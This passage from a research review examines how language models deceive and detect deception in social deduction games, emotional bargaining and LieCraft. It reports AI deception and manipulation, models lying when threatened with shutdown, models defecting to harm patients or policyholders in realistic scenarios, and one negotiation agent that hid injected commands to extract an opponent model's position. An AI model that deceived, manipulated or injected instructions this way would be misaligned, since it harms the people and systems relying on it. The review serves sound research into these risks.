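A listener whose suspicion stood at 0.4 and who scored the next statement 0.9 would move to 0.75.

The headline results are that wolves deceived in 31% of their turns and that 71% to 73% of listeners' accusations were right. The breakdown by role is less clear, because villagers called 107 of their 150 statements deceptive (71%), nearly the same share as wolves (56 of 74, or 76%), although villagers had no secret to protect. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers often admitted to hedging or cautious omissions. The self-reports therefore measure what a model is willing to call deceptive, which is much broader than lying.

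The listeners' precision was also only slightly better than random accusation would have achieved. According to the published counts, they made 702 correct accusations and 213 false ones, so 77% of their accusations were right. Random accusations would have been right 72% of the time, because speakers had labelled 72% of the judged statements as deceptive. The listeners missed 526 deceptive statements and correctly accepted 270 honest ones, which gives a detection rate of 57% and a false-accusation rate of 44%.

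In the paper's table, an average of 58% of listeners flagged an omission, 40% flagged a fabrication, and 51% flagged a statement that its speaker called truthful. Only 28 statements were fabrications, so the difference between omissions and fabrications may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that listeners miss subtle omissions and catch outright fabrications.

Listeners did become more suspicious of wolves over a game, from about 52% to 62%, while their suspicion of villagers stayed near 45%. The increase may often have come too late, since games averaged only 2.6 votes, and the wolves won 70 of the 100 games while the villagers won 10. *WOLF* does not name the model it tested, and it gives the total number of statements as both 7,320 and 324. It is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about how well any model lies.

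### Checking statements against the record

Among Us suits fact-checking better than Werewolf, because players constantly say where they were and whom they saw. In QUACK, Yuan and colleagues used these statements to study three leading models from the first half of 2026: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Each game had five crew members and one impostor on a map of ten rooms. GPT-5.5 first picked out the factual claims in each speech, such as "I was in Storage". An ordinary program then looked up the speaker's movements and marked each claim true, false or uncheckable, with separate labels for near misses. People checked 200 of the results and found 199 correct.

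Crew members had no reason to lie, but about 15% of their claims about where they had been or whom they had seen were false. Among impostors, 22% of checkable claims were false. Overall, 77% of the crew's claims were true, compared with 63% of the impostors'. Some of the impostors' false claims were therefore probably mistakes like the crew's.

Yuan and colleagues describe the impostors' lies as crude because only 1.3% of their false claims were near misses, such as a player claiming to have been in a room "the whole time" after only passing through. A false alibi set in an empty room falls outside this narrow definition because it contradicts the game log completely, yet no other player may be able to refute it. The researchers note that measuring how convincing a lie is would require opponents who respond to it.

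After meetings in which the impostor had made a false claim that could be checked, the crew ejected the impostor 75% of the time. GPT-5.5 crews did so 87% of the time, Gemini crews 80% and Claude crews 58%. The false claim may not have caused the ejection, since a crew member might have witnessed the murder. The crews' accusations were also less careful than their results suggest. Fewer than half named the real impostor, compared with one in five for random guesses. About 45% were based on something the accuser had seen, 43% followed someone else's accusation in the same meeting, and 11.5% had neither basis.

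In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us with four to eight players, all copies of Llama 3.2, a model from 2024. They then used Gemini to sort the deceptive statements by their wording into equivocation (91.2%), falsification (2.2%) and concealment (0.7%). The rest were unclassifiable. On a sample of 50 statements, Gemini agreed with human coders 86% of the time, more often than the coders agreed with each other.

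This result could mean that models prefer vagueness to outright lies, perhaps because their training penalises false statements, but it is at least as consistent with a small model saying little of substance. The published list of categories has none for honest speech. In a separate analysis, 98% of all statements were suggestions or requests, such as "Let's all check Electrical next." Such sentences are neither true nor false, so a classifier that has to choose a kind of deception may well label them equivocation.

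None of the three kinds of deception predicted who won. Equivocation rose with the number of ejections (a correlation of 0.57), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. But longer games would produce the same pattern, because they have more meetings and so more speech of every kind.

### Asking the listeners

If deception means causing false beliefs, the most direct test is to ask the listeners what they believe. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, did this in AmongUs-X, a version of Among Us with one or two impostors. Before anyone speaks at a meeting, and again just before the vote, the software asks every living player how likely each of the others is to be an impostor. An impostor's score for the meeting is

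crew's average suspicion of the impostor before − the same average after.

A positive score means that suspicion of the impostor fell during the meeting. The tests covered 21 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and many smaller open models. They played 1,920 games against copies of themselves, and all but GPT-5.4 played another 6,798 games against other models.

In the games against copies, every model's average score was negative, ranging from −0.005 to −0.167. Mirakhor concludes that impostors won games by killing efficiently and surviving, "without ever successfully deceiving anyone" in this sense.

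The score can't support such a strong conclusion about deception in general. Ana's score in the invented round would be −0.09, although she got the vote she wanted. The score also leaves out what would have happened if the impostor had stayed silent. Suppose that honest players pooling their sightings would alone raise suspicion of the impostor from 20% to 70%. If a good alibi keeps suspicion to 40%, the alibi has worked, but the score is still −0.2.

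The software also intervenes heavily in the conversation. It checks players' claims about their locations against the log and can insert the words "LIE DETECTED" into the listeners' instructions. It gives impostors three lies to choose from: a safe alibi, a way to frame someone, or a false sighting of the victim. It also makes them rewrite any speech that would give them away. The share of impostors' statements containing a false alibi rose from 18% to 55% when this rewriting step was switched on. The experiment therefore tests how well a model delivers a prepared lie to listeners who may have been warned about it.

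Mirakhor considers detection solved, which also goes too far. The measure of detection is

1 − the average of (stated probability − truth)²,

where the truth is 1 for an impostor and 0 for anyone else. Models scored between 0.76 and 0.86. But in a six-player game with two impostors, a crew member who gave each of the other five players a 40% chance would score 0.76 while everyone was alive, without having detected anything. The models averaged 0.75 in those games. With one impostor among six players they did better, averaging 0.88, compared with 0.84 for the same kind of uninformed guess.

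The evidence that the stated probabilities can be trusted also has a problem. Mirakhor reports that they closely matched the real frequencies in games between different models. But in the data for that check, only 2% to 6% of the players being judged were impostors, while the rules of the game imply at least 20%.

The comparison with win rates is more convincing. Among the 20 models that played one another, those that won more often as crew also had more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.81), but those that won more often as impostors were barely better at lowering suspicion (0.22, with a margin of error that includes zero). In 26 of 37 pairs of models, the crew won more often regardless of which model played it. A model's win rate as an impostor in this game is therefore a poor measure of how well it lies.

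### Winning by being agreeable

In some hidden roles, ordinary politeness helps a player more than lying does. In the five-player version of Secret Hitler, three liberals play against a fascist and a player called Hitler, who know each other's roles. Each round, a president nominates a chancellor and everyone votes on the pair. An elected pair secretly draws policy cards and enacts one. The fascist side can win by getting Hitler elected chancellor after three fascist policies have passed. A player who enacts a fascist policy can always claim that the cards drawn left no other choice.

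*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) tested five open models with 12 to 70 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025. Each played at least 100 games with four conventional programs. The models won between 80% and 97% of their games as Hitler, but only 24% to 59% as the other fascist. Hitler mostly needs to seem like a cooperative liberal, which language models do by default. The other fascist has to steer the group more actively.

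The models also agreed too easily. They voted for 55% to 95% of proposed governments, while experienced human players did so for 53%. Their games lasted about eight rounds, compared with 13 for people. Bauer attributes the shorter games largely to this agreeableness, but most of the human games had seven players rather than five, which probably also made them longer.

To measure concealment, Bauer had Llama 3.3 70B read the game so far after every round and guess the model's role. A guess of "liberal" or "unknown" counted as successful deception. Models became easier to identify as the game went on, and those trained to reason at length did worst, partly because their private reasoning sometimes leaked into the public chat. In one typical leak, the model ran out of space before it had marked where its private reasoning ended. A fault in the software around the model could cause such a leak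 as easily as poor strategy. The measure also overstates deception, because an observer who answers "unknown" has no false belief.

The same models were poor at identifying other players' roles. When playing as liberals, they were correct 14% to 44% of the time, and only the two reasoning models beat the 37.5% expected from random guessing. An answer of "unknown" counted as wrong, so a cautious model would look worse than one that guessed.

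Models showed another weakness when Werewolf gained a third side, the Jester, who wins by being voted out. Wolves and villagers therefore both have a reason to keep the Jester in the game. In 60 games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, the Jester won 60% to 70% of the time, and the wolves never won more than 20%. GPT-4.1's wolves voted the Jester out on the first day in 60% to 70% of games, ending their own chance of winning.

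The wolves should have been harder to fool than the villagers. A wolf knows who the other wolves are, so it should wonder why a player who isn't one of them is acting guilty. GPT-4.1's wolves seem to have welcomed suspicion of anyone else, which is usually right in ordinary Werewolf. When the Jester could learn from earlier games, only DeepSeek learned to look suspicious without appearing to do it on purpose. If the games were divided evenly, each combination of model and setting had only ten, so the percentages are rough.

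### Whether lies leave marks in language

A lie detector that needed only a statement's wording would work even without a game log. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for verbal signs of lying in 150 games of Chinese Werewolf among 12 models. They compared only ordinary wolves (1,394 statements) with ordinary villagers (1,791 statements), because players with special roles talk about different things, and they adjusted for the length of each statement and the model that wrote it.

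Wolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing uncertainty, but only about one extra word of each kind in 1,400. A larger difference, in words that intensify emotion, came almost entirely from the word *tai* ("too"). One wolf used it to argue about evidence rather than to express emotion, calling two matching seer reports "too much of a coincidence".

Human ratings showed more differences than the word counts did. Three raters who did not know the speakers' roles scored 392 statements on scales from 0 to 3. They gave wolves higher scores for explaining themselves too much (by 0.42 points), emotional emphasis, presenting themselves as trustworthy and talking about themselves. They found no clear difference in how often speakers made confident claims with little basis.

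Five language models then read one statement at a time and judged whether the speaker was a wolf or a villager. They had first seen two labelled statements for each role from the same speaker model. They were right 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is far too inaccurate to identify a wolf from one statement, although it might be useful alongside other evidence.

Nobody checked whether these statements were true, so the judges were detecting wolves rather than lies. Wolves also know more than villagers and want different things, and either difference could change how they talk. Cui and colleagues partly tested this by having six models write speeches for the same 200 moments in a game. When told they were wolves who should speak like villagers, the models used more words expressing certainty and emotional emphasis than when told they were villagers. The instructions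 changed both the role and the goal, so the test can't separate their effects, but it shows that wording can shift when the public situation stays the same.

Training agents on the game itself, as Sarkar and colleagues did with their crewmates, may help them detect lies more than looking for verbal signs of lying. But those crewmates relied on the whole conversation and their own observations in one small game, so their skill may not carry over to text from other settings.

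### Whether models deceive better than they detect

Agarwal and colleagues began with the hypothesis that deception improves faster than detection as models grow, which earlier studies had suggested. In Hoodwinked, for example, GPT-4 lied convincingly as the killer, and the other players were poor at detecting the lies. The newer evidence is more mixed, and some of it suggests the opposite.

It is hard to compare a model's skill at lying with its skill at detecting lies when it plays against itself, because every successful lie is also a failure of detection. In AmongUs-X, models with more accurate beliefs as crew tended to lose more trust as impostors (a correlation of −0.75). Their impostors may have lost trust because they faced copies of the same good detectives, not because they were bad at lying. The same problem affects Mirakhor's finding that larger models were better at detection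 but no better at deception.

A fairer test changes the model on one side at a time. Yuan and colleagues had each of their three models play the crew against each of the three as impostor, with 30 games per pairing. The table shows how often the crew won.

| Crew | Claude Opus 4.7 as impostor | Gemini 3.1 Pro as impostor | GPT-5.5 as impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 63% | 70% |
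| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 67% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 73% | 77% |

The choice of model mattered more for the impostor than for the crew. Impostors won 13% of their games when Claude played the role and 32% when Gemini did, a gap too large to be luck. Crews won between 71% and 81% of theirs depending on the model, a range that could be luck. Claude's poor record as an impostor may have had little to do with lying. It told falsehoods in 20% of its checkable claims, compared with 22% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Gemini, and it used fewer of its chances to kill than Gemini did.

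The crews usually won these games, and they usually ejected an impostor who had said something false. That doesn't show that the models were better at detection than deception, because the rules of a game can determine which skill looks stronger. In these games, five players can compare what they saw, while the impostor works alone. In *WOLF*, two wolves worked together and nobody's location could be checked, and the wolves usually won.

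Most of these studies used models well behind the best of late 2026, and even the three models in QUACK came before GPT-6 Astra. Astra sacrificed its own minion in Blood on the Clocktower with so little lying that the deception would also be hard to detect by counting lies. Asking the villagers how much they trusted Harper, the Demon, before and after the Undertaker's report would have revealed it.

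## Whether game-playing systems read emotions

People often credit a good bluffer with a talent for reading others, so a program that bluffs well may seem to have that talent too. The worry that AI systems will use people's feelings to deceive them rests on four steps:

1. An AI system can tell what a person is feeling better than other people can.
2. It uses this to choose its next words or its next move.
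3. Its deceptions therefore work more often.
4. Success in games that reward deception is a sign that this is already happening.

In *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) describes how the first three steps might work in smart glasses. A sales agent would make its pitch, watch the customer's face, voice and pupils for a reaction, adjust the pitch and repeat. Rosenberg calls one part of the danger "emotional asymmetry", meaning that the agent can read the customer but the customer can't read the agent, because any feelings it displays are made up. The chapter is a warning about products that companies might build, and doesn't test whether reading feelings makes deception work better.

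Rosenberg also mentions DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned to bluff at Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. But the chapter lists this under strategy, not emotion. The fourth step comes from treating strategy and reading emotions as one skill. Freethink's *Diplomacy game AI can negotiate, form alliances, and persuade people* comes close to doing this. It reports that Cicero's developers think a Diplomacy program has to show empathy, and adds that a program that couldn't recognise a bluff or subtext would soon be in trouble. Since Cicero won, a reader might conclude that it could do all of this.

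### What the poker programs and Cicero had to work with

A poker program receives its own cards, the shared cards and the history of the betting. If two opponents make the same bets, it responds to them the same way, even if one is terrified and the other is bored. Portside's *Hold ’Em or Fold ’Em?* quotes Darren Elias, one of the professionals Pluribus beat, who described its game as "pure numbers and percentages". He had found that an earlier version bluffed too often. After the researchers modified and retrained it, he could no longer find a weakness.

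In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Noam Brown* episode, Brown recalls that some poker players used to dismiss game theory as nonsense and thought a player had to look into an opponent's eyes to work out the cards. Libratus, which was designed only to approximate an equilibrium, then beat four of the best players.

These matches show that a program can win at poker without reading faces, so winning is no evidence that it has this skill. The skill may still be useful, because the professionals had no face to read either, and someone sitting across from a nervous opponent may well gain from noticing. The matches also support half of Rosenberg's asymmetry, because a program has no trembling hands to give away its cards, though this doesn't help it read anyone else.

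Cicero is a more complicated case because it read and wrote English. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, its language model received the conversations, the board, the orders and a skill rating, and otherwise only details such as votes for a draw, the game's settings and the time since the last message. None of these inputs describes how a player feels, and no part of Cicero was designed to estimate it.

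Emotion could still have affected Cicero through the wording of messages. When the developers replaced England's friendly reply with an angry refusal, Cicero predicted an attack. But the replies differed in both tone and content, so a calm refusal might have led to the same prediction. Researchers could test this by rewriting the refusal in several tones and comparing the moves the released program predicts.

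Cicero could also write friendly messages without reading anyone's emotions. The developers gave its language model examples by Diplomacy experts to imitate in its first message of a game, when the other player had not yet written anything. In one example, Austria tells Germany, "I always like to see Germany doing well as Austria". In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of messages, people preferred the ones written with such examples 73% of the time.

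Cicero therefore doesn't support the fourth step either, since it won mainly through strong moves.

### Emotion inside a language model

Unlike poker programs, general language models represent emotion in some form. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, including curiosity, frustration and desperation. These representations tracked the emotional tone of a conversation, and the model's behaviour changed when the researchers altered them.

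Anthropic's researchers concluded that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that it behaves somewhat like a person influenced by an emotion. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* questions whether these states serve the same function as emotions in people and animals. The first two steps of the argument don't depend on the answer, because a model could use information about anger without being angry.

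A model that plays Werewolf therefore probably has some information about the mood of the discussion, and that information may affect what it writes. This makes the first two steps possible but doesn't establish either. The tone of a conversation may not match a player's feelings, since a wolf who writes a furious denial may be calm. The experiment also didn't compare Claude with people at judging feelings or test whether the representations help it deceive.

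### Warmth and anger in bargaining

Research on bargaining provides better evidence that emotional language affects results. But most of it concerns the emotions an agent displays, and an agent can display an emotion without detecting anyone else's.

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for bargaining agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent negotiated with every other over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair, which produced about 120,000 negotiations. GPT-4.5 then scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, and one of the researchers checked a sample of the scores.

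Warm agents reached deals more often, and the agents they bargained with rated them more highly. They also earned more points overall in the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading one issue against another. But they got less out of each deal they reached than colder agents did. Dominant agents got more out of each deal, but this left less for the two sides to share.

Warm agents can earn more overall despite getting worse terms. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 80% of the time and earns 50 points per deal, for an average of 40 points per negotiation. A colder agent that earns 60 points per deal but reaches one only 60% of the time averages 36.

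Vaccaro and colleagues define warmth partly as showing an understanding of the other side's needs, which would require some reading of its emotions. But they scored warmth from the instructions participants wrote before their agents negotiated with anyone. An agent told to express thanks and sympathy would score highly even if it did so at the wrong moments. The study didn't measure honesty, so it can't show whether warmth made false statements more believable.

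The agent that claimed the most value for itself hid commands in its messages that got the opposing model to reveal its bargaining position. This trick had nothing to do with feelings and would not work on a person. The agent then answered any offer worse than that position with "how am I supposed to do that?", a question recommended by the negotiation coach Chris Voss. Its opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 4% of agents.

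People also negotiated with the agents. By March 2024, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations, and the researchers were still collecting data. Their ratings of the experience correlated moderately (0.54) with ratings by AI agents. Vaccaro and colleagues take this as a sign that the findings about warmth extend to people. That inference is reasonable for how pleasant an agent seems, but the correlation is weaker evidence about the prices people would accept.

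In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied a buyer whose emotional state can change between messages. The buyer can be angry, disgusted, fearful, happy, sad, surprised or neutral. A table gives the probability of moving from each state to each of the others. Before every message, the program uses these probabilities to draw the next state and adds an instruction such as "You feel angry" to the buyer's prompt.

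The researchers found good tables by a process modelled on evolution. They started with random sequences of emotions and let each one bargain. They then kept the most successful, combined parts of them, made some random changes and repeated the process. A sequence that failed to produce a deal scored zero. Otherwise its score was proportional to

buyer's saving / (1 + log of the number of rounds),

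where the saving is the share of the gap between the seller's asking price and cost that the buyer won.

GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each played buyer and seller, in 20 scenarios per pairing. Buyers with evolved emotions saved the most in all nine pairings and almost always reached a deal. Even buyers with a fixed negative emotion often got a better price than buyers with no emotional instruction, although their negotiations were more likely to break down. GPT-5-mini sellers conceded more to anger and disgust, and DeepSeek sellers to sadness and fear. Gemini sellers hardly responded to any fixed emotion.

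Each evolved buyer's next emotion depended only on its current one, not on the seller's behaviour, so a buyer might turn from anger to sadness whether the seller had just apologised or lost patience. The language model saw the seller's messages when it wrote the buyer's reply, but the program had already chosen the emotion by then. The evolutionary process selected sequences of emotions that tend to work on a particular model, and the researchers tested each buyer against the same seller it had evolved against. They didn't compare the evolved buyers with buyers whose emotions changed at random, which might also have unsettled the sellers.

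Long and colleagues also report that sellers learned manipulative tactics through this process, including false claims about demand for a product. However, only the buyers evolved. The sellers received no emotional instructions and did not change, so any false claims probably came from the models' ordinary way of playing a salesperson. (The apologies and appeals to empathy that Duffy and colleagues tested in Diplomacy were likewise tactics assigned in advance.)

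Human Diplomacy players also do better when they are friendly, according to Li and colleagues. Efforts to build rapport correlated with gaining supply centres that year at 0.20, apologies at 0.18, and compliments and reassurance at about 0.15 each. These correlations were slightly weaker than the one for talk about moves. Programs that used all these features to predict whether a player would gain centres were right about 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Here too, players with more allies may simply have had more people to write to. As in the bargaining studies, the labels describe what players wrote, not whether they understood the recipient's feelings.

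### When people play against language models

Games with human opponents are the best test of whether these systems deceive people. In *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding*, Shibata, Miki and Nakamura (2023) trained an early agent, Deep Wolf, on games among 15 people. It chose its votes by estimating how each one would affect its chance of winning. It played about as well as average human players in the roles of villager and betrayer (a human character who secretly helps the wolves), but worse than people as a werewolf or a seer, the roles in which a player most needs to be believed.

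A later agent did much better as a wolf. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, first trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 331 games in which 17 expert players had written down their reasoning. The model then played against various other models while the researchers marked its individual choices as good or bad. They generally marked a speech as bad if the other players then voted the speaker out. Like Sarkar and colleagues' training of impostors, this rewarded a wolf for seeming innocent, without any labels for what the listeners felt.

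The agent then played nine-player Werewolf with 14 people who had each played more than 1,000 games. The table shows the 20 games in which copies of the agent made up one team and people made up the other.

| Agent's role | Human players' role | Games won by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Three wolves | Six villagers | 7 of 10 |
| Six villagers | Three wolves | 5 of 10 |

The agent's wolves therefore often beat experienced people, and human wolves beat its villagers half the time. But with only ten games, the true win rate for the agent's wolves could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. In another 30 games with mixed teams, the agent won 62% and the people won an average of 54%, a gap smaller than the margin of error. Ye and colleagues didn't ask the human players which statements they believed, so the results don't show how many of the agent's lies worked.

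The players did have to judge whether each of the other participants was a human or an AI. They were right about this agent 48.9% of the time and about GPT-4o 76.6% of the time. So they often failed to notice that this agent, which was trained on the speech of expert players, was an AI. Spotting a wolf is a separate task, and a villager can do it without knowing whether the player is a human or an AI.

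Prior knowledge also affects what people notice. Ye and colleagues' players had not been told to expect an AI. The 160 people in the human trials of *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* signed a consent form warning that the AI agents might make dishonest statements. Twenty of them each played ten games with six copies of the agent, half as a villager and half as a werewolf. The warning is fair to participants, but it probably makes them more suspicious than they would be in an ordinary conversation.

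Timing can also give a player away. *Time to Talk* (2025) describes a Mafia agent that joined a human group chat and repeatedly decided whether to speak. It wrote 211 of the 2,558 messages in 21 games, and it timed them similarly to the human players. Such an agent removes one clue that people might have used, without needing to know how they feel.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, 2026) compared 35 Mafia games among copies of GPT-4o with 28 games among people. GPT-4 Turbo read the transcripts and tried to name the mafia. It was less accurate on the GPT-4o games, which Kao takes as a sign that the models deceived better than people did. The lower accuracy could also mean that GPT-4o's villagers asked less revealing questions, or that the GPT-4o players all sounded alike. No person tried to catch a GPT-4o player in these games, so the result doesn't show that people would have been fooled.

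### Faces, voices and movement

Text games leave out faces and voices, but *Werewolf Among Us* (2022) provides video recordings and transcripts of groups of four to six people playing social deduction games, labelled with the persuasion strategies the players used. Researchers can use it to train programs to predict those strategies and how the players will vote. Earlier collections consisted mostly of online conversations between two people.

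Two papers used video of human Werewolf games to test models that can process images as well as text. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) tested whether leading models could judge the truth of players' statements and found substantial limitations. A second *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) covers 2,360 statements from One Night Ultimate Werewolf. It judges deception by what the speaker knew at the time, because roles can change during the night without players' knowledge and a player may sincerely claim the wrong one.

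These results count against the idea that current models read social situations better than people do, but they don't directly measure how well models recognise emotions. A model could catch a lie by spotting a contradiction while ignoring the speaker's face, or it could recognise that a speaker is nervous and wrongly conclude that the speaker is lying.

Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built a version of Among Us inside the video game Minecraft, with two impostors and six crew members. The agents have bodies in the game and receive images of what is in front of them. The researchers identified 23 kinds of deception, spoken and unspoken. The unspoken kinds include pretending to do a task, following a victim and walking past a body without reporting it.

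The agents had trouble with perception much simpler than reading a face. When impostors had only a first-person view, they killed nobody in ten games. So in all later matches, the researchers gave both sides a written record of where the other players were or had last been.

Over 192 matches, impostor victories correlated most strongly with killing when no witness was near (0.43), followed by fleeing afterwards (0.41). False alibis had almost no correlation with winning (−0.02). Ahn and colleagues conclude that unspoken deception contributes more to winning than spoken deception. But impostors win by killing, so kills would correlate with victories even if nobody were deceived. The researchers acknowledge that some of this behaviour may simply be competent play.

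Pretending to do tasks is a clearer case of deception, but the results for it conflict. In a further 1,152 matches among 12 models, the three best impostors pretended about 12.6 times per game and the three worst about 1.9 times. Across those six models, the correlation between pretending and winning was 0.72, but with so few models this could be chance. In the earlier 192 matches, which used only two models, there was no clear correlation (−0.07). None of this behaviour involves emotion; an impostor checking for witnesses, for example, needs to know where people are looking but not how they feel.

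### An experiment that would settle the matter

Milkowski and Weninger recommend having people and AI agents play games together to find out how well the agents deceive and detect deception. Researchers could also use such games to test the argument about emotion by controlling which emotional cues the AI receives.

Suppose several people and one AI wolf play Werewolf over video. The people see and hear one another as usual throughout, and the AI always speaks in the same neutral voice. Only the AI's information about the other players changes, at random, from one game to the next:

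| What the AI receives | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Words, voices and faces | How well the AI deceives in an ordinary game |
| The same words rewritten in a flat tone, with no voices or faces | Whether emotional cues help it |
| Words in a flat tone, with voices and faces from other moments | Whether the cues have to match what is happening |
| Words in a flat tone, with the players' own reports of their feelings | How much very accurate reading could help |

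The flat version has to keep every accusation and claim, or the AI would lose evidence as well as emotion. Rewriting takes time, so every game would need the same short pauses.

At fixed points, each person would privately report how afraid, angry or confident they felt, and how likely they thought each of the other players was to be a wolf. The AI and the other people would guess those feelings. If the AI's guesses were closer to the reports than the people's were, that would support the first step. People can misjudge their own feelings, but their reports are a better standard than a count of emotional words. Cui and colleagues found that such a count had a correlation of only 0.16 with human ratings of how emotional a statement was.

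The players' suspicions would test the second and third steps. Suppose that after the AI's false alibi, average suspicion of it falls from 50% to 35% when it has the full cues, but only to 43% when it has the flat text. The cues would have lowered suspicion by a further 8 percentage points. If suspicion falls to 35% either way, the cues don't help the AI deceive, however accurately it guesses feelings. If even the players' own reports of their feelings don't help it deceive, better emotion reading is unlikely to matter in this game.

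Having a human play the wolf under the same conditions would show whether the AI gains more from emotional cues than a person does. Detecting an 8-point difference with 80% reliability would take roughly 220 independent measurements in each condition if changes in suspicion typically vary by about 30 points from one measurement to the next. Several players' judgments of the same alibi would not be fully independent, so the 20 games that Ye and colleagues' agent played against all-human teams would be far too few.

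## Whether deception in games carries over to other settings

Training a language model to win at Werewolf rewards it for lying when it plays a wolf. This training might also lead the model to lie to a customer or a colleague, in either of two ways. The model could become better at deceiving but do so only when asked, or it could become more inclined to deceive without being asked. People often conflate these two possibilities, although most experiments provide evidence about only one.

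### The case for carry-over

In Werewolf, a wolf has to work out what the villagers know, pick a false story that fits, and keep the story consistent as new facts come out. Those skills would help a dishonest salesperson just as much. The tendency to lie could also carry over. A model that has learned "lie when you are a wolf" gets the same reward in training as one that has learned "lie when it helps", and the two would behave differently only later, when given a different job.

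Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, defend the game as a stand-in for situations where deception would help an agent reach its goals. Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, suspect that models learn how deception works from human writing, and that reinforcement learning then encourages it where it increases reward. They argue that a tendency learned this way is unlikely to be specific to one game and may appear wherever the incentives are similar.

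### The case against

Werewolf requires some players to lie, and everyone playing has agreed to be lied to. People who bluff at poker can still be honest at work. In *LieCraft*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) use the term "magic circle", which in game design means a space where rules replace ordinary social obligations. They argue that models recognise when they are in one and behave there in ways that don't carry over to real use.

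A related argument starts from the fact that a language model can continue a text in the voice of many different characters. Shanahan and colleagues, in a 2023 paper that Cui and colleagues cite, explain the behaviour of dialogue agents as role play. On this view, a model told that it is a werewolf plays one much as an actor plays Iago, and the lies are the character's. Training on Werewolf would make the model better at playing that character without changing the helpful assistant, which is a different character.

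Players' consent to being deceived explains why a lie in Werewolf isn't wrong, but training changes a model whether or not the lie was wrong. The deception may carry over if the model learns to lie because lying works, rather than because the rules allow it. Similarly, if a model plays whatever character the situation suggests, as the role-play account holds, it will be honest at work only as long as nothing there suggests the role of a liar. Both sides therefore need to know which features of a situation bring out deception, and experiments can test that.

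### Skill and willingness

In LieCraft, a game built by Olson and colleagues, players decide whether to deceive. At the start of each of three missions, five players secretly choose to cooperate or to defect, which means sabotaging the mission while posing as a cooperator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 95% of the time but was the most successful model when it defected. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected 80% of the time, with less success. The researchers also tested open models altered to rarely refuse requests. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often than the originals but were worse at achieving their goals.

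There is some evidence that ability carries over. In *SPIRAL* (2025), researchers trained models through self-play on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn's three-card poker, and the models' results on reasoning tests improved by up to 10.5%. Practice at bluffing can therefore help with mathematics. But the improvement was in reasoning, such as working out expected values, and the listed tests didn't include honesty. *Evolving Deception* (2026) provides more direct evidence about deception. Agents optimised only for victory settled on highly deceptive strategies, and deceptive strategies also worked well in new scenarios, where the Gemini and Qwen agents won every time. Those scenarios were competitive too, so this only shows skill carrying over from one contest to another.

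Rewarding a model only for winning doesn't always make it better even at the game it trains on. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, rewarded a model only when its side won. In Werewolf its win rate peaked at about 88% during training but ended at about 38%. In Avalon it rose from 23% to 39%. Rewarding the narrower skill of guessing hidden roles worked better. With that reward, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved its accuracy from about 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf. The models could also learn to sway votes, but less easily, since those gains depended more on exactly how the researchers defined the reward.

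### The same model in different settings

Olson and colleagues wrote ten versions of LieCraft with the same rules but different stories. One is a fantasy quest. Eight are realistic, and in these a defector might deny valid insurance claims or secretly give some hospital patients priority. The tenth reverses the sides, so the cooperators are criminals. The table shows how often some of the 12 models chose to defect.

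| Model | Fantasy quest | Average of the eight realistic stories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24% | under 1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 88% | 13% |
| o4-mini | 57% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 45% |
| All 12 models | 40% | 25% |

Most models defected less when the victims were patients or policyholders, which fits the idea of a magic circle, but the two Gemma models defected more. Across all 12 models, the correlation between defecting in the fantasy quest and defecting in the realistic stories is 0.37, and without Gemini it falls to about −0.2. Judging by the fantasy quest alone would greatly overestimate how often Qwen2.5 defects in the realistic stories and greatly underestimate how often Gemma 3 27B does. However, every version kept score in the same way, so the comparison tests the effect of changing the story, not of leaving the game.

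Having something to win isn't always enough to make a model lie. *Lying to Win* (2026) found that none of the three models playing its game deceived anyone when there was no threat, and that talk of winning and losing made little difference. When threatened with shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Flash deceived in 27% of cases and Qwen3 235B in 42%, while GPT-4o still never did.

In Casey and colleagues' game, no agent is assigned the role of liar. Four agents have just over a minute to talk and choose among four rooms, three of which contain food while the fourth is deadly. An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two who share get 1 each, and three or more get nothing. An agent in the deadly room loses a point. One agent is told which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone has this information. The informed agent can score 2 points honestly, by warning the others and claiming a food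 room for itself.

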